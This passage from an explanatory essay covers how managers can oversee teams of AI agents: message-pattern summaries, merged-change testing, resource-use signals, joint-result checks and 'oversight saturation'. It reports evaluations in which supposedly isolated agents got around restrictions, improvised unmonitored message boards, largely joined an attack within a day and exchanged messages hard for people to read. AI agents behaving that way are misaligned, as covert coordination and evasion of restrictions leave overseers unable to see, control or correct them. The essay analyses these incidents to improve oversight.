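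However, ordinary teams also have some of these conditions, such as tasks that nobody can complete as written and storage that several agents share. The first known attempt to get around the restrictions, on May 8, came from an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet but could not open the files it needed. A few days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking others to upload it. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

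The failure of oversight may recur elsewhere more easily than the attack. It required only that the people who saw a warning sign did not grasp its importance, and that those with more authority did not hear about it. That could happen in any company where one team runs the agents and another watches the network.

### What to examine besides single agents

A manager can check the points where agents' work meets. *The Ineliminable Anchor* suggests checking the roles and instructions given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result.

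| What to examine | Faults it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Message channels | Guesses repeated as facts, agents giving orders they should not give | Conflicts between agents that never exchange messages |
| Combined changes | Files that work alone but not together | Faults that appear only with real customers or heavy use |
| Resource use | Duplicated work, blocked databases, unexpected traffic | Faults that use few resources |
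| Joint result | A wrong outcome, whatever its cause | Anything the check's author did not think to test |

As a team grows, reading every message soon becomes impossible. The five agents in the laboratory example described by Passi and Singh exchanged 7,230 words, an average of 723 for each of their ten pairs. At that rate, ten agents would exchange about 33,000 words, which would take more than two hours to read. A hundred agents, with 4,950 pairs, would exchange 3.6 million words, which would take 250 hours.

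Much of the useful information is in the pattern of messages, which software can summarise. The summary could show the manager which agents communicate, who gives assignments, and whether a new channel has appeared. In the OpenAI evaluation, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of the main board. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so anyone could see there was a problem without understanding the messages. Heavy traffic would be much weaker evidence of a problem on a team whose agents may talk freely.

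The manager can check combined changes by having software merge all the agents' work on a copy of the system and test it several times a day. This would catch the file still written for euros, provided a test compares an invoice with a known price. Merging often also means that each test covers fewer new combinations, so the cause of a failure is easier to find.

Resource use is a cruder signal, but it can be hard to ignore. The overloaded software store led OpenAI to discover a compromise that had lasted more than a week. On the billing project, a sudden rise in payment requests could reveal the double charges before any customer complained. But to recognize an unusual rise, the manager needs to know the normal level, which keeps changing in a team that grows every week.

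Checks on the joint result do not need to grow with the team. A program can test whether any invoice has two payments and whether the money received exceeds the amount billed, and these tests are the same for ten agents as for a hundred. They would catch the retry fault even if the manager did not know which changes had caused it. But they detect a fault only after it has affected payments, so they protect customers only if the system runs on test payments first or the company can promptly return the money.

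Someone must also be responsible for each of these checks. If every agent is responsible for its own files but nobody is responsible for the total, the team has the kind of gap the manager is trying to find.

### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for judging these risks. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the paper for the Australian government. The framework distinguishes three settings by how much common authority there is over the agents. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. In the third, agents interact on open infrastructure with no central authority.

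The billing team belongs to the first setting, where the manager's company can inspect and stop everything. If its agents started negotiating refunds with a payment provider's agents, the manager could still stop the billing team's side of the exchange, but could not read the logs of the provider's agents or correct their instructions.

Reid and colleagues list several dangers, including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Oversight is saturated when cases that need human judgment arrive faster than people can deal with them, as happened with the earlier queue of reports. Faults between agents cause saturation sooner, because the manager's work then grows with the number of pairs of agents as well as the number of agents.

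Suppose each agent produces one case an hour that needs the manager, and each pair of agents produces another every 20 hours. At three minutes a case, the manager can handle 20 an hour. That would be enough for 20 agents if pairs produced no cases, but the cases from pairs lower the limit to about 15. A hundred agents would produce about 350 cases an hour. Halving both rates would raise the limit only to 25 agents, compared with 40 if pairs produced no cases.

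Speed matters as well as volume. On July 11, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within the day. A manager who reviewed the team every evening would have found a different situation from the night before. More reviewers would help clear a backlog, but not if the first review comes after the damage. For fast-moving faults, software has to pause the work until a person can review it.

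Reid and colleagues also warn that messages between agents may gradually become unreadable to people. METR's investigators encountered some of this, as many messages on the board were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding work. A manager with a complete log of such messages could see every one and still have little chance of recognising a fault.

### The cost of keeping agents apart

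Cutting links between agents gives them fewer ways to interfere with each other, but agents also benefit from communicating. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official tool so that they can divide up work and finish sooner. The failed phone login is an example of agents sharing too little. An agent that cannot ask another agent about the price column may have to guess, or spend half an hour finding out what the other already knows.

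Sending every message through a lead keeps the number of links between agents low, but the lead may become a bottleneck and may distort what it passes on. One agent's misunderstanding can also spread through the lead to the whole team.

Banning contact between agents may also fail. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation were supposed to have no contact, but they improvised a channel that the company was not set up to monitor. Allowing a fully logged channel might be safer than imposing a ban that agents have a strong incentive to get around. The evidence for this is weak, since OpenAI also suspects that training with the official tool taught its models to look for collaborators elsewhere.

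The manager can restrict particular kinds of communication instead. Agents could share facts freely as long as they give a source for each one, so that an assumed tax rate stays marked as an assumption. An agent that changes a shared table could have to message every other agent that uses it. When the manager wants a second opinion, the agents should answer before they see each other's work, which would at least prevent one from talking the other out of a correct answer. They might still both be wrong for the same reason.
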